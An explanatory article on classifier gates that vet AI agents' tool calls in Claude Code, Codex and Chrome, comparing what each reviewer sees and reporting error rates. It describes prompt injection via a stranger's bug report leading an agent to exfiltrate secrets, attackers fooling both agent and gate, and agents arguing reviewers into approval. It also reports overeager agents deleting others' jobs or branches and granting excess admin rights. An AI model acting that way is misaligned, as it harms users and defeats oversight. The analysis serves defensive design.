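# Safety classifiers that vet an AI agent's actions when the triggering instruction is untrusted

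## Agents, approvals and untrusted instructions

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. It runs commands, edits files or sends messages, and reads each result before choosing the next step. Some of those actions can leak data or destroy work, so products check them first. In early coding agents, the check was usually a person clicking "approve". Increasingly, it is a gate, which is software that checks a proposed action before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or hands it to a person. Some gates are lists of fixed rules. Others are reviewer models, which are language models separate from the agent whose actions they check. Product documentation often calls reviewer models "classifiers".

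Vetting an agent's actions is hard because the same action can be fine or disastrous depending on who requested it. For example, sending a file to an outside server is theft if the request came from a stranger rather than the file's owner. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and sometimes that text starts the agent's task.

### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program on the user's machine combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The program carries out the tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this loop until the model answers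 the user. A single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

So the model never runs anything itself. It writes a request, and ordinary software executes it. A gate sits in that gap.

The prompt also grows with each call, because each new prompt repeats the previous one word for word and adds the latest result at the end. (Codex substitutes a condensed version once the text gets too long.) By the fortieth call, the model is reading a single long text that contains the user's request, the agent's earlier calls and everything those calls returned, including files, error messages and other people's comments.

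### A bug report from a stranger

For example, a small software company might have a public code repository where anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a public bug report. The maintainer, who is in charge of the project, asks a coding agent to reproduce the bug described in a new issue. The agent reads the issue, installs the project, runs it and gets an error. Then it proposes a tool call that would send the project's configuration file to an address outside the company. Configuration files often hold passwords and access keys. If the maintainer never approved that destination, the upload would be exfiltration, which means sending private data to a place its owner did not agree to.

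No person or program involved has all the relevant information. The maintainer knows what she asked for, what the file contains and whether the company has any business with that address, but she may have only skimmed the issue, and she may be away. The author of the issue knows what it says and why, and perhaps who owns the address, but has no authority over the agent or the file. The gate receives the proposed call and whatever part of the record its designers chose to pass along. The call itself doesn't show who owns the address or whether the maintainer would mind.

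The call also does not show why the agent proposed it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering article about the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may understand the goal and want to help, but be overeager and go beyond what the user authorized. It may have made an honest mistake about what the action affects. Someone may have planted instructions in the material it read. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said at the time it did not see in practice. Any of the first three could easily explain the upload in the bug report example. Perhaps the agent thought an outside debugging service would help (Anthropic's incident log describes an agent that tried to share a script through a public code-sharing site for a similar reason), mistook the address for one of the company's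 own servers, or followed a line in the issue asking for the file. The upload submitted to the gate could be identical in all three cases.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. Direct injection arrives as the instruction itself, while indirect injection arrives in material the agent reads, such as a web page or bug report. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it leads an agent into harmful actions.

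Sources use "direct" slightly differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies it to cases where the user is the attacker and types malicious content into the system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) also applies it to an attacker's instructions that reach the agent through a user who has been fooled. The fooled user is the harder problem for a gate, because that user has real authority.

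Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and the databases ran them. Developers largely solved the problem by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database could never read the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this fix isn't available for language models because they don't handle instructions and data separately. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He calls such systems "inherently confusable" and thinks the risk may never go away entirely.

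*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses *p* for the developer's instruction, *d* for the outside material, and F(*p* || *d*) for the model's computation, where || means joining the two texts end to end. In its example of a bug-fixing agent, *p* tells the agent to inspect a bug report and fix the problem, and *d* is the report. The report's author can put instructions in *d*, and F receives *p* and *d* as a single string.

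Developers label the parts of an agent's input. Codex, for instance, marks messages with roles such as system, developer and user, ranked by priority. But the label is only one cue in the text, and the model may give other cues more weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They put identical passages of ordinary web text under different role labels and trained a simple classifier (a "probe") to tell from the model's internal state which label a passage carried. Since the passages were the same, the probe could only learn the effect of the label. They then gave the probe text written the way users write. In three models, it rated such text 88% to 99.7% likely to be user text when the text carried the user label. When the text carried the tool output label, the rating should have been near zero, but it was still 79% to 88%.

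That is fairly strong evidence that these models identify the speaker largely from how the text sounds. Confusion about the speaker also seems to affect behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

Training an agent to ignore every instruction it finds in outside material would break it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, explains that users give agents incomplete tasks and expect them to pick up further instructions as they work, for example from tool descriptions and add-ons. To reproduce the bug in the bug report, the agent has to follow a stranger's instructions about which version to install, which page to open and where to click. The maintainer wants the agent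 to follow those instructions and ignore one that asks for the configuration file, although both may be in the same numbered list.

Training still helps a lot. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts to attack its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. But a stranger with access to a public issue tracker can try more than once, and after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5% to 6%.

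### Who started the task

In the example so far, the maintainer wrote the request, and the agent encountered any hostile text while carrying it out. The gate can therefore compare the agent's actions with a trusted request. "Reproduce this bug" does not authorize sending the configuration file to an outsider, and a gate can detect that mismatch without seeing the text of the issue.

Now suppose the company has set up its agent to start automatically whenever someone opens an issue, with the issue's text as its task. The triggering instruction, meaning the message or event that starts the agent's work, then comes from the outsider. A gate that checks whether the upload fits the instruction may well approve it, because whoever wrote the instruction wanted the upload. Much the same happens if the maintainer pastes in text that a stranger sent her. Anthropic acknowledges that its model-based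 defences use the user's intent as their reference point, so a classifier finds nothing unusual when the user types the harmful instruction.

An agent that delegates work to another agent, called a subagent, can create the same situation even when no outsider types an instruction. In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, the delegating agent's order appears where the user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorized to the subagent.

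The line between a trusted and an untrusted start is not always sharp. If the maintainer types "do whatever this issue asks", she has started the task, but the stranger has written nearly all of it. The distinction still matters because the gate can compare an action with the request when an insider starts the task, but needs some other ground for blocking the action when an outsider does.

### Why approval moved from people to gates

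The obvious safeguard is to ask the maintainer before anything leaves the machine. Claude Code originally asked for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and it still does in manual mode. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August, its article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97%. The article does not discuss the earlier figure, so the rise could reflect a different mix of users or tasks as easily as users taking less care.

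Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many people click through by reflex, noting that users reject 39% of plans when Claude presents a whole plan for approval. The comparison offers some support for this, but people also reject plans because they would have done the job differently, and they rarely have such preferences about small actions like listing a folder.

Users also find ways to avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. OpenAI saw similar habits in its own staff's use of Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe users who switch to full access, write rules so broad that they permit nearly anything (a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python"), or approve commands they do not fully understand.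 *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats misread permission prompts as a standard security failure that designers should plan for.

For many users, the realistic alternative to a classifier is no check at all. Anthropic acknowledges that for someone who reads every approval prompt carefully, using a classifier is arguably worse than approving actions manually.

Automated review also saves time by interrupting people less often. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, the limits that the operating system enforces on files and networks. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. A reviewer model approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Fewer interruptions benefit users,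 but they also benefit companies that sell agents, so these companies have an interest in the outcome when they report on how badly manual approval works.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar design from Google, in which a separate model vets each action the browsing agent proposes, though the user is still involved before purchases and other sensitive steps. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default, and a second model then reviews actions in the user's place (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). When an agent starts automatically, for example because a stranger opened an issue overnight, there may be no user available to approve its actions.

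### Two ways to be wrong

A gate's approval rate is different from its error rate. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 tool calls, 20 dangerous and 980 harmless, and the gate approves or blocks each one.

| | Gate allows | Gate blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Harmless calls | 931 | 49 | 980 |

The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the gate allows, here 3 of 20, or 15%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Although the gate blocks most dangerous actions and few harmless ones, about three in four of its blocks (49 of 66) are false alarms, because harmless actions are so much more common.

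A gate can easily avoid all false negatives by blocking every action, or all false positives by allowing every action.

A person who approves 97% of prompts would refuse 30 of the same 1,000 calls. Those 30 might include all 20 dangerous calls or none of them, so the person's false-negative rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Measuring it requires a test in which someone knows beforehand which calls are dangerous. Anthropic has since run such a test with paid testers, and its gate caught far more dangerous calls than they did.

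Tests of prompt injection often report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that end with the harmful action carried out. This rate measures the agent and the gate together. If 100 attacks get the agent to propose 10 harmful calls and the gate allows 2, the attack success rate is 2%, while the gate's false-negative rate is 20%. A low attack success rate can therefore come from an agent that rarely proposes harmful calls, even if the gate is mediocre.

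All these figures depend on someone labelling each call as dangerous or harmless, and the text of a call is not always enough to decide. The upload would be one of the 980 harmless calls if the maintainer had told the agent to send the configuration file to a contractor at that address, but it is one of the 20 dangerous calls if the instruction came from the stranger's issue.

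## What the gate is allowed to see

A reviewer model needs more than the text of the call to tell those two uploads apart. Any other part of the agent's record might help, but strangers wrote some of it, and the agent, which may be the one making the mistake, wrote much of the rest. The makers of Claude Code, Chrome and Codex have each described what they pass to the reviewer, and they made quite different choices.

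### Three sets of inputs

In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages, every tool result, and the short descriptions the agent attaches to its calls, leaving only the part of each call that will run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reviewer model also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, but not read-only calls such as file reads and searches.

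That still leaves the classifier a fair amount of evidence. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the command that runs it may be short and look harmless. But the earlier tool call that created the file contains the script's text, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what the script does.

The documentation's description covers only review requests that Claude Code itself sends. Newer versions can instead have Anthropic's server check actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests, where the same stripping may or may not apply.

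Chrome's browsing agent has a reviewer model called the User Alignment Critic, which judges whether a proposed action serves the user's stated goal. Parker writes that Google designed it to see only metadata about the action and no "unfiltered untrustworthy web content". A later article, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), describes the same arrangement. Neither source lists what the metadata contains. It presumably includes the kind of action and the site involved, since the Critic could hardly judge anything without those. The word "unfiltered" also leaves open the possibility that the Critic sees some web content after processing.

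Codex gives its reviewer much more. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual page for the feature, describes a compact transcript that typically includes the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, along with the exact request awaiting approval. The reviewer is a Codex agent and can run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. It receives the agent's written justification for the action but not its hidden reasoning, the private text a model produces before it answers. In a March 2026 code change, OpenAI kept the justification in the record the reviewer reads but stopped repeating it elsewhere in the prompt.

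| | Claude Code auto mode | Chrome User Alignment Critic | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's wishes | User messages | The stated goal | User messages |
| The pending action | The call, without its description | Metadata | The exact request, with the agent's justification |
| Earlier tool calls | All except read-only lookups | No | Relevant ones |
| Tool results and web content | No | No unfiltered web content | Relevant outputs |
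| The agent's visible prose | No | No | Updates shown to the user |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | No | No | No |
| Other information | CLAUDE.md, a list of trusted destinations, some checked facts | None mentioned | Read-only checks, rarely |
| Which actions it reviews | Mainly shell commands and network operations | Each proposed action | Requests that would otherwise wait for a person, mostly to go beyond the sandbox |

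The bottom row probably helps explain the rest of the Codex column. Reading a long transcript takes time and money, and Codex does this only for the small share of actions that leave the sandbox.

In a long session, a gate may receive less information than its designers intended. Auto mode's classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so an early instruction such as "don't push" can be lost if Claude Code later condenses the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed deny rule for any restriction that must hold. In Codex, when the user's messages alone exceeded the allotted space, the program used to replace the entire transcript with a one-line placeholder. The reviewer might then have to assess a network request without the tool call and result that explained it. OpenAI later changed the code to keep a shortened transcript.

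Neither coding product's gate reads hidden reasoning. Anthropic considers it useful to split the work between the gate and a separate monitor that does. The gate can catch a model that conceals its intentions but breaks a rule when it acts, while the monitor can catch a model whose actions look innocent, which the gate alone would miss. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in Auto-review, where a model that strategically hides its intent could write an approval request that looks benign.

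### The case for withholding text

A reviewer model is a language model, so text that misleads the agent could also mislead the reviewer. The simplest protection is to keep that text out of the reviewer's prompt, because the reviewer can't follow instructions it doesn't read. Anthropic removes tool results from the reviewer's input and calls this its primary defence against prompt injection at this layer.

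Often the gate doesn't need that text, because it can compare the action with the user's request. In Anthropic's example, a file tells the agent to send the project's secrets to an outside address. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still reject the call because nothing in the user's request justifies sending the secrets, whether the idea came from the file or the agent. Parker similarly argues that the Critic has less context but a simpler job, since it only has to approve or reject.

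The protection is partial. Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the Critic *directly*. The agent still reads the page before it writes the call, so a page can affect the gate by influencing what the agent writes.

Anthropic removes the agent's own prose for a different reason. It worries that the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. This could happen without an attacker. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training an agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval check as an obstacle. They give the decision to a separate model with a narrower job, but that model still reads the agent's updates and justification. The two companies largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether the reviewer needs to be shielded from what the agent writes.

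Letting the gate read the untrusted text can also help, because the gate may recognize the attack. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested eleven gates on recorded agent steps that earlier researchers had labelled safe or unsafe. Some of the steps came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in material the agent reads, and the gates could read the history containing those instructions. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 98% of the 352 unsafe AgentDojo steps and blocked about 1% of the 868 safe ones. It did just as well when the researchers withheld the user's request, presumably because the planted instruction was enough to show that the step was harmful.

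A gate like auto mode's doesn't have that clue. But AgentDojo's planted texts were a fixed set from 2024, aimed at agents. An attacker who knew the gate would read the same text could write it to fool both the agent and the gate, so the 98% is weaker evidence of how much context helps against such an attacker.

### Comparing different inputs

Anthropic gives its classifier user messages and tool calls, a combination it settled on after trying others. The classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

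A classifier given only tool calls has no record of the user's request, so a command that deletes a branch of a project looks alarming even if the user asked for it. It is more surprising that the fuller transcript did worse, since extra information should help. Anthropic tentatively suggests that a short transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the decision.

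This is fairly weak evidence for a general rule. Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison. Its set of real overeager actions held only 52 cases, so a single case would move the miss rate by about two percentage points. The published result also combines the effects of adding the agent's prose and the tool results, so readers can't tell which of them hurt performance. Overeager actions involve no attacker, so the comparison doesn't measure how well stripping protects against injection.

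The classifier's model has also changed, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March to a current default of Claude Sonnet 5. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risk and working out what the user wanted, so a newer model may handle a long transcript better.

To isolate the effect of the agent's prose, Demirkiran and Ernstberger deleted the "thought" in each recorded step, where the agent explained what it was about to do, and kept everything else. Without the thoughts, Sonnet 5 caught the same share of unsafe AgentDojo steps, and the share of safe steps it wrongly blocked fell by 3.2 percentage points from about 8%. They attribute the improvement to removing thoughts that echoed the planted instructions.

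This result is decent independent support for stripping the agent's prose, since Sonnet 5 is auto mode's default reviewer, although the researchers used a different prompt. It doesn't show the failure Anthropic was worried about, in which the agent's arguments win approval for a dangerous action, but the agents in these recordings had no particular reason to persuade a gate.

Other models reacted in the opposite way, blocking more of the safe AgentDojo steps when they couldn't see the agent's thoughts. The increase was 3.6 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick, 5.0 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and 11.9 for AgentDoG, a small model built for judging agents. These models apparently relied on the agent's explanations to recognize safe actions. A designer who copies auto mode's inputs but uses a different reviewer model could end up with a worse gate.

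The same experiments suggest why the user's messages are so valuable. In AgentHarm, a benchmark in which the user's own request is usually the harmful part, removing the thoughts did not hurt Gemini's performance when it could read the request. When the request was also withheld, removing the thoughts lowered Gemini's catch rate on harmful steps by 4.4 percentage points. Gemini seems to look for intent in the agent's explanation when it can't get it from the user. The researchers ran this check only on Gemini. Withholding the request also lowered Gemini's catch rate on the unaltered steps, from 83% to 76%. In AgentHarm, the request exposed actions that might otherwise have passed, whereas in Anthropic's comparison it mainly served to excuse actions that looked dangerous.

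Even the way a call is written can change the verdict. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote each call as a shell command, the form coding agents mostly use, without changing what it would do. The verdicts of the two leading commercial models, Gemini and Sonnet 5, hardly changed, but four of the five specialized gates blocked 21 to 47 percentage points more of the safe AgentDojo steps. One of them, TS-Guard, went from blocking 7.8% of safe steps to 29%. A short program that converted the commands back into the standard format removed the effect, though it would not work on arbitrary code.

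### Losing track of where a value came from

Stripping tool results removes provenance, the record of where a piece of text or a value came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent acts on "job abc123" although the user never named such a job. The agent may have found the identifier by querying the system, made it up, or copied it from something a stranger planted. Without the tool results, the classifier can't distinguish these cases. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against injection.

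In one incident from the company's log, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. A gate that could read the listing might have been able to check who owned the job. Auto mode's classifier can't read the listing, so it treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user approves it.

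That principle requires users to be specific when they approve an action. According to Anthropic's documentation, the approval has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a shared branch's history) doesn't authorize a force-push, because the message doesn't name the branch.

Tool calls can sometimes supply the missing provenance. For example, auto mode allows the agent to delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session. If the agent chose the job's name in the command that created it, the classifier can match that command to the deletion. The match is presumably harder if the cluster assigned an identifier afterwards, because that identifier came back in a tool result.

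The agent can also supply some missing information. Suppose it proposes to delete a folder whose path is held in a variable. If nothing in the transcript sets that variable, the classifier blocks the command because it can't determine which folder would be deleted. The agent can then repeat the command with the path written out. This is safer than accepting an explanation from the agent, because the computer will delete the folder at that path. The classifier still can't determine how the agent chose that path.

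Codex's reviewer is better placed here, since its transcript may well include the output that contained an identifier. But it then has to rely on that output. Tool output can include a system's own job listing, which is good evidence of who owns a job, or a comment on a public page, which is not. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, though they do not attribute those cases to tool outputs in particular.

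### Checked facts instead of raw text

The program that runs the agent can restore some of the lost information more safely by looking it up itself and giving the gate only the answer. Claude Code does this before commands that could discard unsaved work. Some commands in Git, the system that most programmers use to track changes, reset a project and discard anything not yet committed (saved to the project's history). These commands are harmless if there is no uncommitted work, so Claude Code runs Git's status command itself and shows the classifier whether any exists. Anthropic notes that this check includes new files even when the repository's own settings would hide them.

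Similarly, the risk of pushing code, which uploads committed changes to another copy of the repository, depends on the destination. Pushing to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one may be a leak. In August, Anthropic reported that the classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs.

Facts like these resist injection because they have few possible values. A stranger can write anything on a web page but can't fit an argument into a field that holds only "public" or "private". Such facts also seem to help the classifier. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, found attacks that got past auto mode. Anthropic then hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about its environment, and it missed fewer attacks. In the March comparison, by contrast, adding raw text made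 the classifier worse. The tests were different, and Anthropic also gave the classifier new rules on handling data, but together the results suggest that the kind of information matters more than the amount.

When a fact is missing, the classifier has to make an assumption. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it treats a repository as private unless the host and name suggest otherwise or something it can read shows that the repository is public. If the agent looks up the repository's visibility and gets the answer "public", the classifier never sees that answer because it is a tool result. But if the user typed the same fact into a message, the classifier would take it into account. This seems slightly inconsistent with the August description of an automatic check, though perhaps that check doesn't cover every destination.

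Users and administrators can also tell the gate, in ordinary prose, which repositories, storage and internet domains belong to their organization. By default, auto mode trusts only the working folder and the repository's configured remote copies. Claude Code ignores any such description in a repository's own settings files, because a repository from elsewhere could otherwise grant itself permissions. It does pass CLAUDE.md to the gate, and that file is often in the repository too, so this part of the input is only as trustworthy as the people who can edit the file.

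Users can also set up a small program, called a hook, that annotates a tool call's result for the classifier. Whoever writes the hook has to keep outside text out of the annotation, or the classifier will see the kind of text that the stripping was meant to remove.

The classifier can rely on a claim by the agent if other software enforces it. When a sandboxed command needs the network, the agent lists the hosts it wants to reach, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. If the classifier approves, those hosts are opened for that command only. Anthropic's software checks each connection against the list, so the agent can't reach a host it left out.

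The research system in *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies the same idea to permission. Its gate uses the proof language Lean to check tool calls against a policy. Before the gate admits a call, the surrounding program takes a snapshot of the official records and works out from them the facts that the policy requires. In one example, a planted note claims that a customer has already approved an action. The note has no effect because the agent can't satisfy the policy by repeating a claim. Real confirmation from the user is valid only once, for one exact proposal and one version of the records.

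Codex has a looser version of this. If the user overrides a denial, OpenAI's software adds an approval marker that covers one retry of that exact action. The reviewer treats the marker as context and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users approve that kind of action.

Checked facts only cover questions that the designers anticipated and that have an answer in some trusted record. Git can show whether uncommitted work exists, but it has no record of whether the maintainer would mind the agent sending a particular file to a particular address.

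### The bug report under each design

We can only infer from each gate's published inputs how it would handle the upload in the bug report example. Auto mode's classifier would receive the maintainer's message, the commands that installed and ran the project, and the command that uploads the configuration file. It would not receive the text of the issue, the error message or anything the agent wrote about its plans. The address isn't on the trusted list and the file may hold passwords, so the classifier would probably block the upload. The agent's reason for the upload should not change the verdict.

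The classifier would probably also block the upload if the address belonged to the company but nobody had listed it. If the maintainer had told the agent to send the file to a contractor, the classifier could read her message but might still block the upload, because Anthropic puts sending code or secrets outside the organization in a category that the classifier should never approve. She might then have to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

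In Codex, the default sandbox blocks network access, so the upload would reach the reviewer as a request for an exception. The reviewer's transcript would probably include the issue's text, the error output and the agent's justification. If the address appeared only in the issue, the reviewer could infer that a stranger had supplied it. If the address belonged to one of the company's own servers, the reviewer could discover this by searching the project's files and avoid a false alarm. The drawback of giving the reviewer this context is that the issue's author writes part of it.

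Chrome's agent works through web pages, so suppose the maintainer asks it to reproduce the bug in the company's web application, and the agent tries to attach the configuration file to a form on an unrelated site. If the metadata includes the destination and shows that a file is involved, the Critic would probably veto the action as irrelevant to the goal. With sparser metadata, the action might look like an ordinary form submission, which reproducing a bug could easily require.

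The two coding gates would probably differ more over an action that fits the request. Suppose the issue says an extra package is needed to trigger the bug, and the agent tries to install it. Auto mode allows packages that the project already declares, but this isn't one of them. Its classifier would receive an install command for a package the maintainer never mentioned, and couldn't tell whether the name came from the issue, the project's documentation or the agent's faulty memory. Codex's reviewer could find the package in the issue, which would explain the install command. It would still have to decide whether a request to reproduce a stranger's bug also authorizes installing software the stranger recommends.

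## How a gate decides, and how often it errs on ordinary work

Most of a coding agent's actions never reach a reviewer model. In Codex, the sandbox lets routine actions run without review. Claude Code puts each action through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies decides the outcome. The reviewer model comes last and handles the actions that simpler checks can't settle.

### The order of checks in auto mode

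Users and administrators can write rules that deny a kind of action, allow it, or always ask a person about it, and these rules take effect before the classifier reads anything. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of those rules, such as one allowing any command that starts the Python interpreter, allowed nearly everything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier. It keeps narrow ones, such as a rule that allows one particular test command, though Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that its author didn't foresee. An optional setting sends every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay.

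Next, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder. The user can inspect those edits later through version control, so reviewing each one beforehand would add delay and little safety. But edits to Git's internal data, shell startup files and Claude Code's own settings go to the classifier, because they can change what later commands do or what the agent is allowed to do. If a command would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, Claude Code instead asks the user when running in a terminal, and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

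The classifier reviews nearly everything else, mostly shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations outside the project. The maintainer's agent can read the bug report and edit a test file without any model reviewing those actions, but the classifier reviews its attempts to install the project, run it or upload the configuration file.

### A fast answer, then a slower one

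The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers "block" or "allow" in a single token, without reasoning, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If it answers "allow", the action runs. If it answers "block", Claude Code submits the same text again with a different closing instruction, which asks the model to reason before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need the slower reasoning. The second stage also needs less computation because the server can reuse nearly all the work it has already done on the identical text.

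Both stages apply the same rules. The prompt tells the classifier to judge what an action would really do, whatever its wording. A chain of commands joined together counts as one action, for example, so a harmless first command can't hide a harmful second one. Anthropic then ranks the rules in four levels:

| Level | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard denial | Blocks the action whatever the user has said | Sending secrets outside the organization |
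| Soft denial | Blocks the action unless an exception or the user's explicit request covers it | Force-pushing, deploying to production |
| Exception | Lifts a soft denial | Installing packages that the project already declares |
| Explicit user request | Lifts any remaining soft denial | "Force-push this branch" |

By default, the only hard denial concerns exfiltration. The list of soft denials is long. In March, Anthropic described more than twenty block rules, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The current list is much longer and includes merging a change that no person has approved and disabling a test for a security feature.

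Anthropic has also relaxed some rules. In March, the defaults blocked pushing code straight to a project's main branch because doing so skips review, but the current defaults allow it. An action that counted as dangerous in a test last spring might therefore count as harmless today, so error rates from different months aren't strictly comparable.

Organizations can add their own rules at each level, written in ordinary prose. But a developer's personal exception can override an organization's soft denial. An organization that wants a firm limit needs a hard denial or, better, a fixed deny rule that applies before the classifier runs.

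### What counts as permission

Anthropic says the rules on what the user has authorized are a tricky part of the prompt. The classifier has to decide whether the user authorized the specific action, which is a stricter test than whether the action relates to the user's goal. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent deleted every remote branch that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only local branches. Under auto mode's rules, the request is too vague to authorize an irreversible deletion. Likewise, "can we fix this?" doesn't authorize anything because it is a question.

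An approval normally covers one action. If the maintainer approves one force-push, the next one needs a new approval unless she gave standing permission. Restrictions last longer. If she types "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployments until she lifts the restriction in a later message, even if the agent concludes that she has already done the review.

A request can also be specific and still not cover what the agent proposes. Anthropic describes an internal case where a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control over the account. The classifier blocked the action because the role didn't match the request.

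Codex's reviewer can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorized (OpenAI, 2026, *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*). So a low-risk action can go ahead even if the user never mentioned it. This sensibly avoids pointless interruptions, but it makes the outcome depend on the reviewer's estimate of the risk.

### After a denial

In both products, a denial goes back to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Codex passes on the reviewer's rationale, while Claude Code usually gives only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. Anthropic writes that a false alarm requires one retry and that the agent usually finds another way, but gives no figure.

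An agent that can retry after a denial can keep attempting blocked actions, so both companies limit repeated denials. Auto mode pauses after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. According to OpenAI, Codex stops the agent's current turn (its work on one user message) after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Auto mode's session total also counts denials spread thinly over many hours, which Codex's shorter window would miss.

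These limits work best when someone is there to take over. In March, an unattended Claude Code session ended when it hit the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long overnight job, but the limit no longer stops an agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions while nobody is watching.

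In Claude Code, much as in Codex, a user who disagrees with a denial can mark the action for a retry. Claude Code blocks the action if the classifier returns no usable answer, for instance because a separate safety filter refused its request.

### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic published error rates for the two stages in March 2026, using three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second was 52 real overeager actions, which employees had denied at the time or which came to light afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts that Anthropic generated, many of them disguised.

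| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Exfiltration missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first stage blocked, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch a dangerous action that has already passed. In the real traffic, it cut false alarms from about 850 to 40, a reduction of 95%. It also added misses by releasing about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught, and about one in 25 of the exfiltration attempts.

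That is probably a good tradeoff for a product people use regularly, because the fast stage alone would make about one harmless call in twelve fail. Many users would then presumably go back to skipping all checks.

Anthropic does not specify whether the 10,000 calls behind the 0.4% false-positive rate include file reads and project edits, which skip the classifier. If they do, the false-positive rate among the calls the classifier reviews is higher than 0.4%.

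Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes by an agent that was trying to help. But it is based on only 9 misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 9% to 30%. The 1,000 exfiltration attempts give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but those attempts were synthetic.

The confidence interval covers only the luck of the draw. It does not cover how the 52 cases got into the set, which required somebody to notice each one. Overeager actions that looked fine to everybody are missing, and the classifier might well miss more of those. Anthropic also tuned the fast stage on this same set, so its 6.6% is likely to be optimistic. (That figure would be 3.4 cases out of 52, so it is presumably an average over several runs.)

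### Mistaking a hint for consent

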